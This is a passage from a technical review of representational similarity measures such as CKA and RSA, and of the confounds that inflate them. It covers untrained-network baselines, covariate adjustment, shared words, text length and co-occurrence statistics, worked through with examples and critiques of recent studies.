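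Newer tests disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well four measures separate 35 image models into families. They divided the gap between the average scores within and between families by the typical spread of the scores. RSA reached 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual units) 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. They did not test CKA. Their criterion assumes that models in the same family should be more alike than models from different families, which they acknowledge may be wrong where families converge. It could also favor measures that detect architecture when the researcher cares about learned content.

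Khaous and Wisniewski found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 audio representations similarly. Much of that agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls, and CKA ranked some of the trained models higher or lower than the other measures did. The choice of measure may therefore matter little when differences are large but a lot when they are small.

### The same function with different representations

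Even a perfect measure of representational similarity would not show whether two networks compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove this for networks with two linear layers in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Such a network maps an input x to hidden activations h = W₁x and then to an output W₂h. As in the argument for CCA, the second layer can undo any invertible linear map Q of the hidden activations, but the inner product between the hidden activations for inputs i and j changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ.

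The four-prompt models A and B differ by such a Q, so with suitable next layers they would give identical outputs despite their CKA of 0.74. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes what the network computes but not the hidden representation, so every similarity score stays the same.

A network's hidden activations can vary so much without affecting its performance on the task that Braun and colleagues could arrange them in the shape of an elephant. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, and its predicted labels stayed the same on the whole training set. Yamins and Nayebi prove that CKA can approach zero even for networks that compute the same function and match exactly up to a linear map, because duplicating a unit multiplies its weight in the score.

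Trained networks don't normally have arbitrary hidden representations, so something must restrict them. Braun and colleagues show that a linear network's function determines its Gram matrix if the network minimizes either the total size of its weights or the total size of its hidden activations and second-layer weights. The two conditions produce different Gram matrices, so networks with the same function can still score below 1 if they meet different conditions. Robustness to noise in the weights requires the second condition, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs require neither.

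Trained networks may therefore be similar partly because they share a pressure toward small or robust weights. RSA reliably indicates shared function only where such a pressure has determined the representation, and nobody has shown this for large language models.

### Remedies and the noise they amplify

The simplest remedy is to remove the largest components from both models and compute the score again. In the first example, removing one component lowers CKA from 0.995 to 0, showing that the models share nothing else. Removal also raises the effective dimension from 2.2 to 50 and increases the chance baseline, so the researcher has to rerun the permutation control. The removed component may be real shared content, and researchers haven't agreed on how many components to remove. In the second example, removal doesn't help because no component dominates.

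Whitening rescales every direction to the same variance, which turns CKA into a form of CCA. In the second example, the private feature becomes one of eleven equally weighted directions, and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.91. But whitening also gives noise the same weight as everything else. If each model also has 1,000 unrelated noise directions of variance 0.001, ordinary CKA is still 0.98, while whitened CKA with unlimited inputs is 10/1,011, or 0.01. With 1,024 inputs, the effective dimension of 1,011 gives a chance baseline of about 0.99, so any two such models would look nearly identical.

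Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random seeds and checked whether each layer's best match in another copy was the corresponding layer. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 1.4% of the time with average CCA correlation. In transformers, the measures performed about equally well, so CKA's advantage depends on the network.

A compromise is to whiten only partly, as in ridge-regularized CCA. This gives a direction of variance λ the new variance λ/(λ + κ). Setting κ = 0 gives full whitening, and a very large κ gives ordinary CKA. In the example with 1,000 noise directions, κ = 0.1 gives a score of 0.91, the same as without the noise. This works because 0.1 lies between the variance of the noise and that of the feature. No value of κ would work for a rare deception feature with less variance than the noise.

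Researchers can instead compare only the part of each representation that carries the property of interest. If they choose one direction in each model, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two directions. Larger features can then no longer mask the absence of a smaller one. But noise along the chosen directions lowers the score. If half the variance along each direction is independent noise, two identical features have a correlation of 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Finding the direction in the second model also requires labeled examples for that model, which transferring a probe was supposed to avoid.

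## Similarity that comes from the inputs and the architecture

Two untrained networks can score far above chance on a representational similarity measure, because inputs that are alike before a network processes them tend to stay alike afterwards, whatever its weights. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to know how much similarity the inputs and the architecture produce without it.

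### Why random layers keep similar inputs together

An untrained layer multiplies its input by random weights and then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the layer is wide, the multiplication roughly preserves the distances between inputs. ReLU then changes those distances predictably. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that each layer shrinks the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small. *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014) shows that a random network's activations retain enough information to recover the original data.

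For a very wide random layer and two inputs at an angle θ, the cosine between their activations is

new cosine = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Pairs of inputs with cosine similarities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 have output cosine similarities of 0.32, 0.61 and 0.91. The weights don't appear in the formula, so two such networks with different random weights have nearly the same Gram matrix. The formula also preserves the order of input pairs from least to most similar. If all inputs have the same norm, even random networks of different depths rank the pairs almost identically, so rank-based RSA between them is close to 1.

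In an untrained transformer with small, random parameters, attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, usually gives those tokens nearly equal weight. The last token's activations then depend mostly on which words the prompt contains, much like the activations of the two word counters that passed the permutation test.

### The untrained-network baseline

A researcher can measure this effect by giving both networks new random weights, changing nothing else, and computing the score again. Repeating this with several sets of random weights shows how much this baseline score varies.

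Cui and colleagues randomized networks by drawing new weights from a normal distribution, shuffling the trained weights, or adding heavy noise to them. Their CKA of 0.99 between random networks came from the noise method and only 20 images. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that the summary token of vision transformers looked highly aligned before training, and thought this was probably an artifact of the initialization.

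Kapoor and colleagues also followed pairs of image networks through their first ten epochs (passes through the training data). The earliest layers were already well aligned before training because they compute nearly linear functions of the image. Training sometimes lowered their alignment slightly. Most of the remaining alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. They conclude that input statistics and architecture drive most of the alignment, rather than the final solution to the task. But one epoch of ImageNet, one of their two datasets, contains more than a million labeled photographs, so alignment that appears during it is still learned. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) likewise reports 30 to 100 times more alignment between trained models than between randomly initialized ones.

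A trained score above the baseline is evidence that training added similarity. A score below it doesn't show that training added none, because training may replace the arrangement that random weights gave two models with a new one that they share. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two sets of small photographs resembled each other in their early layers but resembled untrained networks much less. Subtracting the baseline from the trained score therefore doesn't measure how much of the similarity was learned. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained copy is more informative because it shows how much of the original arrangement remains.

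### Covariate adjustment step by step

Covariate adjustment removes the input structure from the trained models' own similarity tables. Cui and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Build a table of similarities between the raw inputs, K₀, by the same rule as the models' tables. For linear CKA on images, this means inner products between pixel values. For RSA, it means Euclidean distances.
2. For each model, find the multiple of K₀ that fits the model's table best. For a table K, the multiplier is α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩.
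3. Subtract αK₀ from K, and do the same for the second model with its own multiplier.
4. Compare the two residual tables with the original measure. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, so first set any negative ones to zero and rescale the rest.

If the tables are centered and there are no negative eigenvalues to repair, the adjusted score depends on only three CKA scores:

adjusted score = (r_XY − r_X0 · r_Y0) / √((1 − r_X0²)(1 − r_Y0²))

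Here r_XY is the CKA between the two models, and r_X0 and r_Y0 are their CKA scores with the inputs. The product r_X0 · r_Y0 is the similarity the models would have if they shared only the input structure.

| First layer of ResNet-18 | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| A trained network and its fine-tuned copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The adjustment puts the pairs in the expected order. If the two networks in each pair are equally similar to the images, the formula implies that the random networks have a CKA of about 0.99 with the images and the trained ones about 0.91. In that case, the random networks' adjusted score of 0.43 describes only the 2% of their tables left after the adjustment. With 20 images, residual tables with an effective dimension of 8 would reach 0.43 by chance, so this score is not evidence that random networks share anything besides the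 input structure.

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly still doesn't change its adjusted CKA or RSA score. Rotation leaves the representation's table unchanged, and rescaling multiplies the table, α and the residual by the same factor, which cancels in the final comparison. But the score now also depends on how the researcher encodes the inputs, since brighter images or a different color scale can change K₀.

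In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured the share of pairs that scored clearly above pairs of random networks. Regressing out the inputs raised that share, averaged over the network's eight blocks, from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, adjusted CKA detected every trained pair and ordinary CKA detected none. None of these measures detected any trained pairs beyond the fourth block. Regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the inputs helped in deep blocks, but it also discards whatever the network had computed up to that point.

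The adjustment helped most in comparisons across datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and measured how far each copy had moved from the original. Copies tuned on languages less like English should have moved farther. The rank correlation with this expectation was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 after adjustment, though with only four languages. When they used similarity to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the adjustment barely changed the correlation, from 0.139 to 0.145.

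### When the covariate is wrong or incomplete

A covariate that is unrelated to both models does little harm because α is close to zero, so the adjustment changes almost nothing. An inaccurate version of the right covariate is more dangerous because the adjustment appears to have worked. Suppose that two models each have a similarity of 0.9 to some input property and are otherwise unrelated. Their similarity to each other is 0.81, and adjusting for the property lowers it to 0. If the covariate used has a similarity of only 0.8 to the true property, the adjusted score is 0.61, which could be mistaken for learned similarity.

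Adjusting for pixel similarity doesn't fully remove the effect of the inputs, even in random networks. When two such networks are very wide, their similarity tables are the same curved function of the input similarity table. Subtracting a straight-line fit leaves the same remainder in both, so the adjusted score can stay near 1. Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of the input similarity didn't improve the fit in their data, but they acknowledge that the relation may be more complicated in deeper layers.

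Adjustment can also create disagreement. Suppose one model registers only whether a prompt is harmful, another registers only whether it contains the word "kill", and the input table reflects both properties equally. The models' similarity before adjustment is 0. After regression, each model's residual is its own property minus the other model's property, so the two residuals have a correlation of −1. Adjusted CKA sets negative eigenvalues to zero, which brings the score back to 0, but RSA has no equivalent step.

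### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used the untrained-network baseline to argue that similar representations do not imply similar reasoning. They gave 16 language models 200 problems each from four benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main results come from 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters served as a check. All CKA scores are uncorrected and use the last token of the prompt.

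| Comparison | Result | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, untrained and trained models | 0.864 and 0.612 | 91 pairs of models, all 800 problems |
| CKA, hard and easy problems | 0.897 and 0.830 | 91 pairs; 201 problems solved by at most 4 models, 224 solved by at least 10 |
| CKA, before and after the decision | 0.875 and 0.274 | 91 pairs; layers before and after the point where a probe can first predict correctness |
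| Accuracy of a transferred correctness probe | 66%, against 62.9% for always guessing the commoner outcome | all ordered pairs of models |
| Answers changed by removing the probe's directions | 1.5% | the 5 problems that all 14 models solved |
| The same, on more problems | 5.5% | 8 models, 60 to 100 problems each |

Chance could most easily have inflated the higher similarity on hard problems, because these models are thousands of dimensions wide and each set has only about 200 problems. But to explain the result, chance would have to inflate similarity much more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. If the true similarity were the same on both sets and the effective dimension were 50 on the easy problems, it would have to be about 106 on the hard ones. Nearest-neighbor overlap, whose baseline doesn't depend on width, was also higher on hard problems (0.645, against 0.584). In four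 models without instruction tuning, similarity was 0.962 on the hardest set, which had 173 problems, and 0.827 on the easiest, which had 100, although having fewer problems should raise the baseline.

The mix of benchmarks is a bigger concern. Within single benchmarks, hard problems scored 0.110 higher in science, 0.084 higher for misconceptions and 0.007 higher for everyday situations, but 0.122 lower in mathematics. These differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the problems are pooled. Much of the pooled difference may therefore come from how many problems each benchmark contributes to the two sets.

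Usama and Chang attribute the pattern to attention, which they found to be more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved. But the maximum of their diffuseness measure rises with prompt length, and they didn't divide by that maximum, so longer prompts could produce the same correlation.

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is too large to dismiss as a sampling effect, but a few large components could cause it. Usama and Chang do not report neighbor overlap for this comparison. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.274 after the decision.

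The paper attributes another baseline, a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, to differences between the models' vocabularies. A simpler explanation is that each token still has a fixed vector at that layer, so if every prompt ends with the same token, the last token's vector is the same for every prompt and there would be no measured similarity, whatever the vocabularies.

The evidence on correctness is weaker still. The probe beats the majority baseline by about three percentage points, which may be because it detects which benchmark an input comes from. If most models do badly on the same benchmark, detecting that benchmark is enough to predict errors in all of them. The paper also doesn't describe how a probe was applied to a model of a different width.

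Usama and Chang conclude from the ablation that models encode correctness without using it. The ablation covered only five problems, so 1.5% is about one changed answer in 70 if all 14 models took part. More importantly, the removed directions predict whether an answer will be right, not which answer the model will give, so removing them might not change the answer even if the model uses them for something else.

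### Does training make language models more alike?

Usama and Chang infer from the untrained baseline that training drives models apart. The similarity between the untrained models is not due to chance. A CKA of 0.864 on 800 problems would arise by chance only if the effective dimension were about 690, and the models also shared 59% of their nearest neighbors, when chance would give less than 1%. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, using debiased CKA, reports that training makes seven other language models more similar. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that whether training drove one pair, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, apart depended on the measure.

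| Study | Inputs | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | 800 problems, four benchmarks | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | the same | mKNN | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* | 200 questions, one benchmark | debiased CKA | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | at most 48 words or phrases | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
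| Cárdenas Piepereit | the same | mKNN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Both of Cárdenas Piepereit's CKA results could be due to chance. With 48 inputs, random vectors with as many dimensions as these models' activations have a CKA of about 0.9. If a few very large dimensions dominate the trained activations, as Cárdenas Piepereit suspects, their effective dimension is close to 1 and the chance baseline is about 0.02. The CKA scores would then be weak evidence about shared content, while neighbor overlap is higher for the trained models.

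The other conflict is harder to resolve. The four benchmarks in Usama and Chang's study differ in length and format, and these differences can show up even in an untrained network's representations, while the 200 questions all come from one benchmark. The choice of layers also matters. Usama and Chang's trained models reached 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained average of 0.864, so their low overall score seems to come from the late layers. The debiased result is the more reliable of the two CKA comparisons because it removes inflation, but it covers only one set of questions. Together, the studies don't support a general claim that training makes language models less alike.

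### When categories dominate the score

Mixed benchmarks are one case of a general problem with categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, based on winning entries in both tracks of a 2026 competition, argues that when images span many categories, CKA mainly measures whether models agree on the categories. The Re-Align Workshop's report on the competition, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, splits a representation into X = M + W, where M replaces each input's representation with the average for its category and W contains the deviations from those averages.

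CKA squares variances, so M can dominate even when W is just as large. Suppose differences between ten categories account for half of each model's variance, spread equally over nine directions that both models share. The other half is spread equally over 200 directions that are unrelated between the models. With unlimited inputs, CKA is 0.96, even though the models share no structure within any category.

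The control is to compare inputs from a single category. M is then the same for every input, so centering removes it. The entry used photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid. It selected 1,000 of 6,250 candidate images, on which about 141 vision models had an average CKA of only 0.446.

That average isn't a fair estimate of how similarly the models represent dogs, because an optimizer searched for the images that lowered CKA the most. A random sample of dog photographs would separate the effect of the category from the effect of the search. Restricting the set to dogs also leaves some categorical structure, contrary to the claim in *Dogs aren't Cars*, because breeds are themselves categories that ImageNet models learn to distinguish. Subtracting each breed's average representation in each model would be a stricter control.

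Categories don't always inflate the score. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and found about the same similarity as for all images together. But they compared copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds, and these copies may agree on much finer details than 141 different models do.

The other half of the competition asked for the 20 most similar vision models. The winning set had an average CKA of 0.759 and consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, which process images through local filters (*Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, Re-Align Workshop). In preliminary tests, a set of vision transformers scored 0.49 and 0.39, while the winning set scored 0.68 and 0.65. *Dogs aren't Cars* infers that limited capacity forces models into similar solutions. But the competition didn't vary capacity independently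 of architecture, and the winning set included VGG-11, which has more than 130 million parameters.

### When the baseline is what one wants to measure

*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architectural family was the main predictor of similarity between image models, even on images unlike their training data. An untrained baseline helps explain this effect by showing how much of it is present before training. If a researcher wants to know how architecture shapes representations, subtracting that baseline would remove part of the effect they are studying.

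Adjusting for input structure can remove meaningful similarity, because two models that learn the same fact about the world also learn it from their inputs. Cui and colleagues treat input structure as a confounder, a common cause that makes two models look related when they aren't. According to the Platonic hypothesis, however, models agree because their data share a structure. Adjusting for a detailed enough description of the inputs would therefore remove everything the models have in common, and a score of zero would mean only that the description was complete.

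The covariate determines what the adjusted score measures. Adjusting for pixels leaves the similarity that pixels don't explain, and adjusting for object categories leaves similarity in how the models represent individual images, apart from their categories. Cui and colleagues accept that some neuroscience questions require keeping the input structure, and they expect adjustment to change little when all models are given the same dataset. If untrained models already score high, the trained models' score is little evidence that they learned to represent a property such as deception in similar ways.

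## Similarity that comes from shared words and text statistics

The untrained-network baseline misses the similarity that two models gain from training on similar text. In an untrained network, each word starts with a random vector, so "doctor" is no closer to "nurse" than to "gravel". Training moves "doctor" toward "nurse" in nearly any language model because the two words often appear in the same passages.

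Two trained models can have similar representations without sharing the property under study. Both receive the same words in the prompts, and both may encode a prompt's length and format. They have also learned similar co-occurrence statistics, the counts of which words appear near each other in the training data. Researchers can control for words and length by choosing prompts carefully. Co-occurrence is harder to control for because it is part of what the models learned, and researchers disagree about whether to treat it as a confound at all.

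### Same word or same meaning

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much a shared word adds to similarity inside a single model. They took 407 nouns and verbs with two distinct senses from a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) in both sentences | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
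| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each sentence, they recorded activations inside the model's feed-forward blocks at the target word, and they used the cosine between two sentences' activations as the similarity. The lexical contribution ratio compares the four averages:

ratio = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

If a shared word adds w to the similarity, a shared meaning adds m, and the two effects add up, as they roughly do in the data, then the ratio is (w − m)/(w + m). The word's share of the total is (1 + ratio)/2, so a ratio of 0 means that word and meaning each contribute half.

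In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%. The largest of the nine models, with 70 billion parameters, had a ratio of 0.45, and its average similarity was 0.117 for same-word pairs and 0.076 for same-meaning pairs.

The design may favor word identity over meaning because it uses activations at the target word itself, where word identity is presumably strongest. Also, GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the word "bank" it can't use a later mention of a river. BERT, which reads in both directions, reached a lower minimum of 0.21, although LLaMA-2-13B, which reads from left to right like GPT-2, came close at 0.25.

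Ait Hou and Hwa then tried to remove the word signal. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation from the word's, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, lowered the layer-averaged ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 made the ratio negative, which they interpret as eliminating the confound, although a negative ratio means only that meaning now contributes more than the word does. They had also picked the directions that best separate words from their synonyms, so removing them was bound to make synonyms look more alike.

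All of this concerns overlap inside one model, but it takes only a small inference to conclude that word identity also raises scores between models. If two models each place sentences containing "bank" close together, their similarity tables agree on those entries whatever else the models represent. The size of this effect is unknown because the ratio doesn't convert into a CKA score, and many comparisons use the last token of a prompt instead of the ambiguous word.

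*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whole sentences, which is closer to the usual setting. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A layer with randomly arranged representations would pass a third of the time.

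In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, failures occurred at every depth but became less common in later layers. Two models trained to place similar texts together passed almost every test in which the distractor changed a name or other entity. They still struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as color, or who did what to whom.

A layer can fail a test without representing words strongly. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recover each token from its activation, and these did worst in the middle layers, roughly where the models failed the most tests. Scores on standard benchmarks of sentence meaning often dipped there too. Both wording and meaning seem hard to read out of those layers, so we can't assume that whatever isn't lexical is semantic.

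### Length and format

Length affects similarity most directly when researchers average a text's token activations, a step called mean pooling. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain why with a simple model. Each token's activation is a vector μ, common to all tokens, plus random noise. Averaging n tokens keeps μ and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer texts end up closer to μ and therefore to each other. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens,

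expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the noise's average squared length divided by that of μ. In their simulation, ρ is about 41. Two random texts of 100 tokens each then have a cosine of 0.71, while a text of 100 tokens and one of 333 have a cosine of 0.79.

One test of how length affects similarity used 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest explained 52% to 75% of the variation across problems in how close the activations for the other languages were to those for Python. Earlier researchers had cited this closeness to argue that code models process other languages in a Python-like form. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French and 33% between English and German.

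Length clearly affects similarity here, but it doesn't explain why Python would look central. Python solutions are usually the shortest, and shorter texts have lower cosines with everything under the formula. The formula therefore predicts that Python will look more distant than the other languages, with the effect shrinking as the lengths become equal. This prediction fits the regression but contradicts Mitra and Kumar's claim that short programs made Python look closer.

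This effect on cosines within one model carries over to comparisons between models. Suppose two models share nothing, each follows the formula with ρ = 41, and the prompts range from 10 to 100 tokens. In both models, the expected cosine is 0.20 for two of the shortest prompts and 0.71 for two of the longest. The noise in each cosine is only about 0.01, so RSA on the two models' tables of cosines is close to 1. Subtracting each model's average activation before computing the cosines removes μ, and RSA falls to about zero.

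In real models, subtracting the average activation does not always remove the effect of text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average cosine between comments. In the language model DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. After they subtracted the average activation and rescaled, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. The length effect remained but changed shape, because very short and very long comments each occupied their own region of the representation space.

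Choosing a model trained for sentence similarity didn't reliably help. One such model, BGE, went from 0.452 to 0.612 without centering, while another, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

Liu and Shu also built a null model for length. Liu had previously found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, compared with their earlier trend and with liberals' comments. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which preserved the lengths but not the topics, authors or dates. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The equivalent for two language models is a restricted permutation null that shuffles only among prompts of similar length.

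Mitra and Kumar recommend computing CKA on individual tokens to avoid the problem, since this involves no pooling. (They wrongly add that CKA is invariant to every invertible linear map, but centering does remove μ.) However, word identity alone could produce a high score in their own CKA experiment, which matched tokens with the same spelling in the two languages and compared them within the same model. They found an average CKA of 0.9997 in Mistral-7B and take this as evidence of genuine convergence. Some sentence pairs may also have had as few as three matched tokens, and with three rows the chance baseline of CKA is at least 0.5.

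### The same problem in brain research

Neuroscientists have already had a similar argument about brain scores, which measure how well a regression on a language model's activations predicts brain activity in people who read or hear the same text. An influential study found that GPT2-XL predicted essentially all the predictable activity in one dataset, and that even untrained models scored well. Some researchers concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, might be built to predict the next word, and that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like.

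Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the data, focusing on brain scans of people reading short passages. The earlier study had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could land in both. With that split, a model that encoded only which sentences came close together in time, and nothing about their language, outperformed GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. Like a free shuffle on grouped prompts, the random split ignores which items belong together.

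They then kept each passage entirely in one set. The untrained GPT2-XL now added nothing beyond two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. An untrained network can encode length because its nonlinearity turns inputs centered on zero into outputs with a positive average, so summing over tokens, as they did, gives longer sentences larger totals. Length could also explain part of the similarity between untrained language models whenever researchers sum activations over prompts of different lengths.

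For the trained GPT2-XL, sentence length, position and static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context) explained most of the brain score. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. Feghhi and colleagues conclude that a high brain score is weak evidence of shared computation. The match isn't meaningless, though, because static embeddings encode a good deal about what words mean.

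### How to build a lexical baseline

A lexical baseline for two language models starts with a table that covers the same pairs of prompts as the models' own tables but comes from the text alone. Researchers can build several, each richer than the last:

| Table | Entry for two prompts | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | difference in token count; same template or not | surface form |
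| Word counts | cosine between their word-count vectors | shared words |
| Static embeddings | cosine between their averaged word vectors | related words, in any order |
| Co-occurrence | the same, with vectors built from corpus counts | associations in a known corpus |

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses to photographs with language models' representations of the captions, and then with counts of the captions' tokens. The counts explained a substantial part of the match. It repeated the test with whole words instead of tokens, a useful check when two models split words differently.

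For the co-occurrence table, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a usable recipe based on the English Wikipedia. Whenever two words appear d positions apart in the same article, with d at most 16, add 16/d to their count. Divide by the total to get the probability P(i, j) of each pair, and add up the pairs to get the probability P(i) of each word. The entry for words i and j is then approximately

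log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

which is positive if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict. The main directions of this table give each word a vector, and averaging the vectors over a prompt gives the prompt's row.

Regressing out a word table can remove meaningful signal along with the shared words. In the four-prompt example worked by hand earlier, the adjustment removed only the verb "kill". A full word-count table also includes "my neighbor", which appears in both harmful prompts, and "a frozen process", which appears in both harmless ones. Its CKA is 0.95 with a table that records only harm, but 0.26 with a table that records only the presence of "kill". Regressing out all the words would therefore remove about 91% of the harm table, even if both models represented harm perfectly.

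The alternative is to change the prompts so that words and meaning come apart. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, used paraphrases to check whether the similarity of questionnaire items came from their wording. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each item with a language model, forbade the questionnaire's stock phrases, and averaged the paraphrases' embeddings. They compared the result with four other tables:

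- similarity of the original items
- similarity predicted from surface features alone, such as shared words, shared openings and length
- what remained of the original similarity after they regressed out those features
- similarity after they deleted every word found in at least half the items

In all three questionnaires, items meant to measure the same trait stayed more alike than other items after the wording controls. A comparison between models would be stricter if each model received different paraphrases, because giving both the same paraphrases only adds to the text they share.

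Even good paraphrases tend to keep the topic words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by writing each abstract rule in two vocabularies with no words in common and computing CKA between the model's activations for the two versions. A high score can't come from shared words, though it could still come from shared length or sentence pattern. To compare two models, a researcher could give each model a different version.

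Same-word contrasts instead hold the words fixed and change the meaning. "The nurse warned the patient" and "The patient warned the nurse" have identical word counts. For each such pair, the analyst subtracts one sentence's activation from the other's, then compares the two models on these differences. The untrained word counters from the permutation test would produce differences of exactly zero. Any agreement must come from word order or something computed from it, though this could be as simple as which noun comes last.

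### A worked partial correlation

Suppose that two models' similarity tables correlate at 0.70, which looks impressive. Their correlations with a word-count table are 0.75 and 0.80. The words alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. The partial correlation, which has the same form as the adjusted score for input structure, is

(0.70 − 0.60) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.10 / 0.397 = 0.25

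The words account for 56% of the variance in the first model's table and 64% in the second's. With that variance removed, the correlation between the tables falls from 0.70 to 0.25, so the models share some structure that the words don't explain, but much less than the original correlation implies.

As with input structure, even the 0.25 depends on having the right covariate. The models may give rare words more weight than simple counts do. If the counts correlate at 0.93 with the similarity that the models respond to, the models' true correlations with it are about 0.81 and 0.86. Their product is 0.70, which accounts for all of the correlation between the models. A small positive remainder after adjustment is therefore poor evidence of shared meaning, but a large one is more convincing because, without shared meaning, only a very bad word table could produce it.

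In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues built a table of the similarities between 5,000 common English nouns for each of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, a model's table correlated at 0.74 with the combined table of the other seven, but at only 0.20 with one built from FastText's static word embeddings. They didn't compute the correlation between models after controlling for FastText. If the combined table correlates with FastText at between 0.2 and 0.4, this partial correlation would still be about 0.73, so FastText would explain little of the agreement between models.

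A low correlation with a reference model may reflect how researchers extract the vectors as much as what the vectors contain. BERT, itself a trained language model, did even worse than FastText as a reference, at 0.11, so the FastText result doesn't establish that static word statistics explain almost nothing. Agreement between models also depended on the prompt, at about 0.80 when every noun appeared in the same fixed sentence and 0.57 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each noun over 50 natural sentences. A fixed sentence may emphasize properties that FastText's vectors don't capture, such as how many tokens the noun splits into. A table for token count and word frequency would be an easy way to test this.

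### Is co-occurrence structure trivial?

The strongest case against subtracting text statistics comes from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and a linear probe can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its representation. Interpretability researchers often cite such findings as evidence that models represent the world. Karkada and colleagues show that all three patterns also appear in simple word embeddings, which learn only from word co-occurrence.

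Four seasons are enough to see how counts turn into a circle. Suppose that the normalized co-occurrence is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

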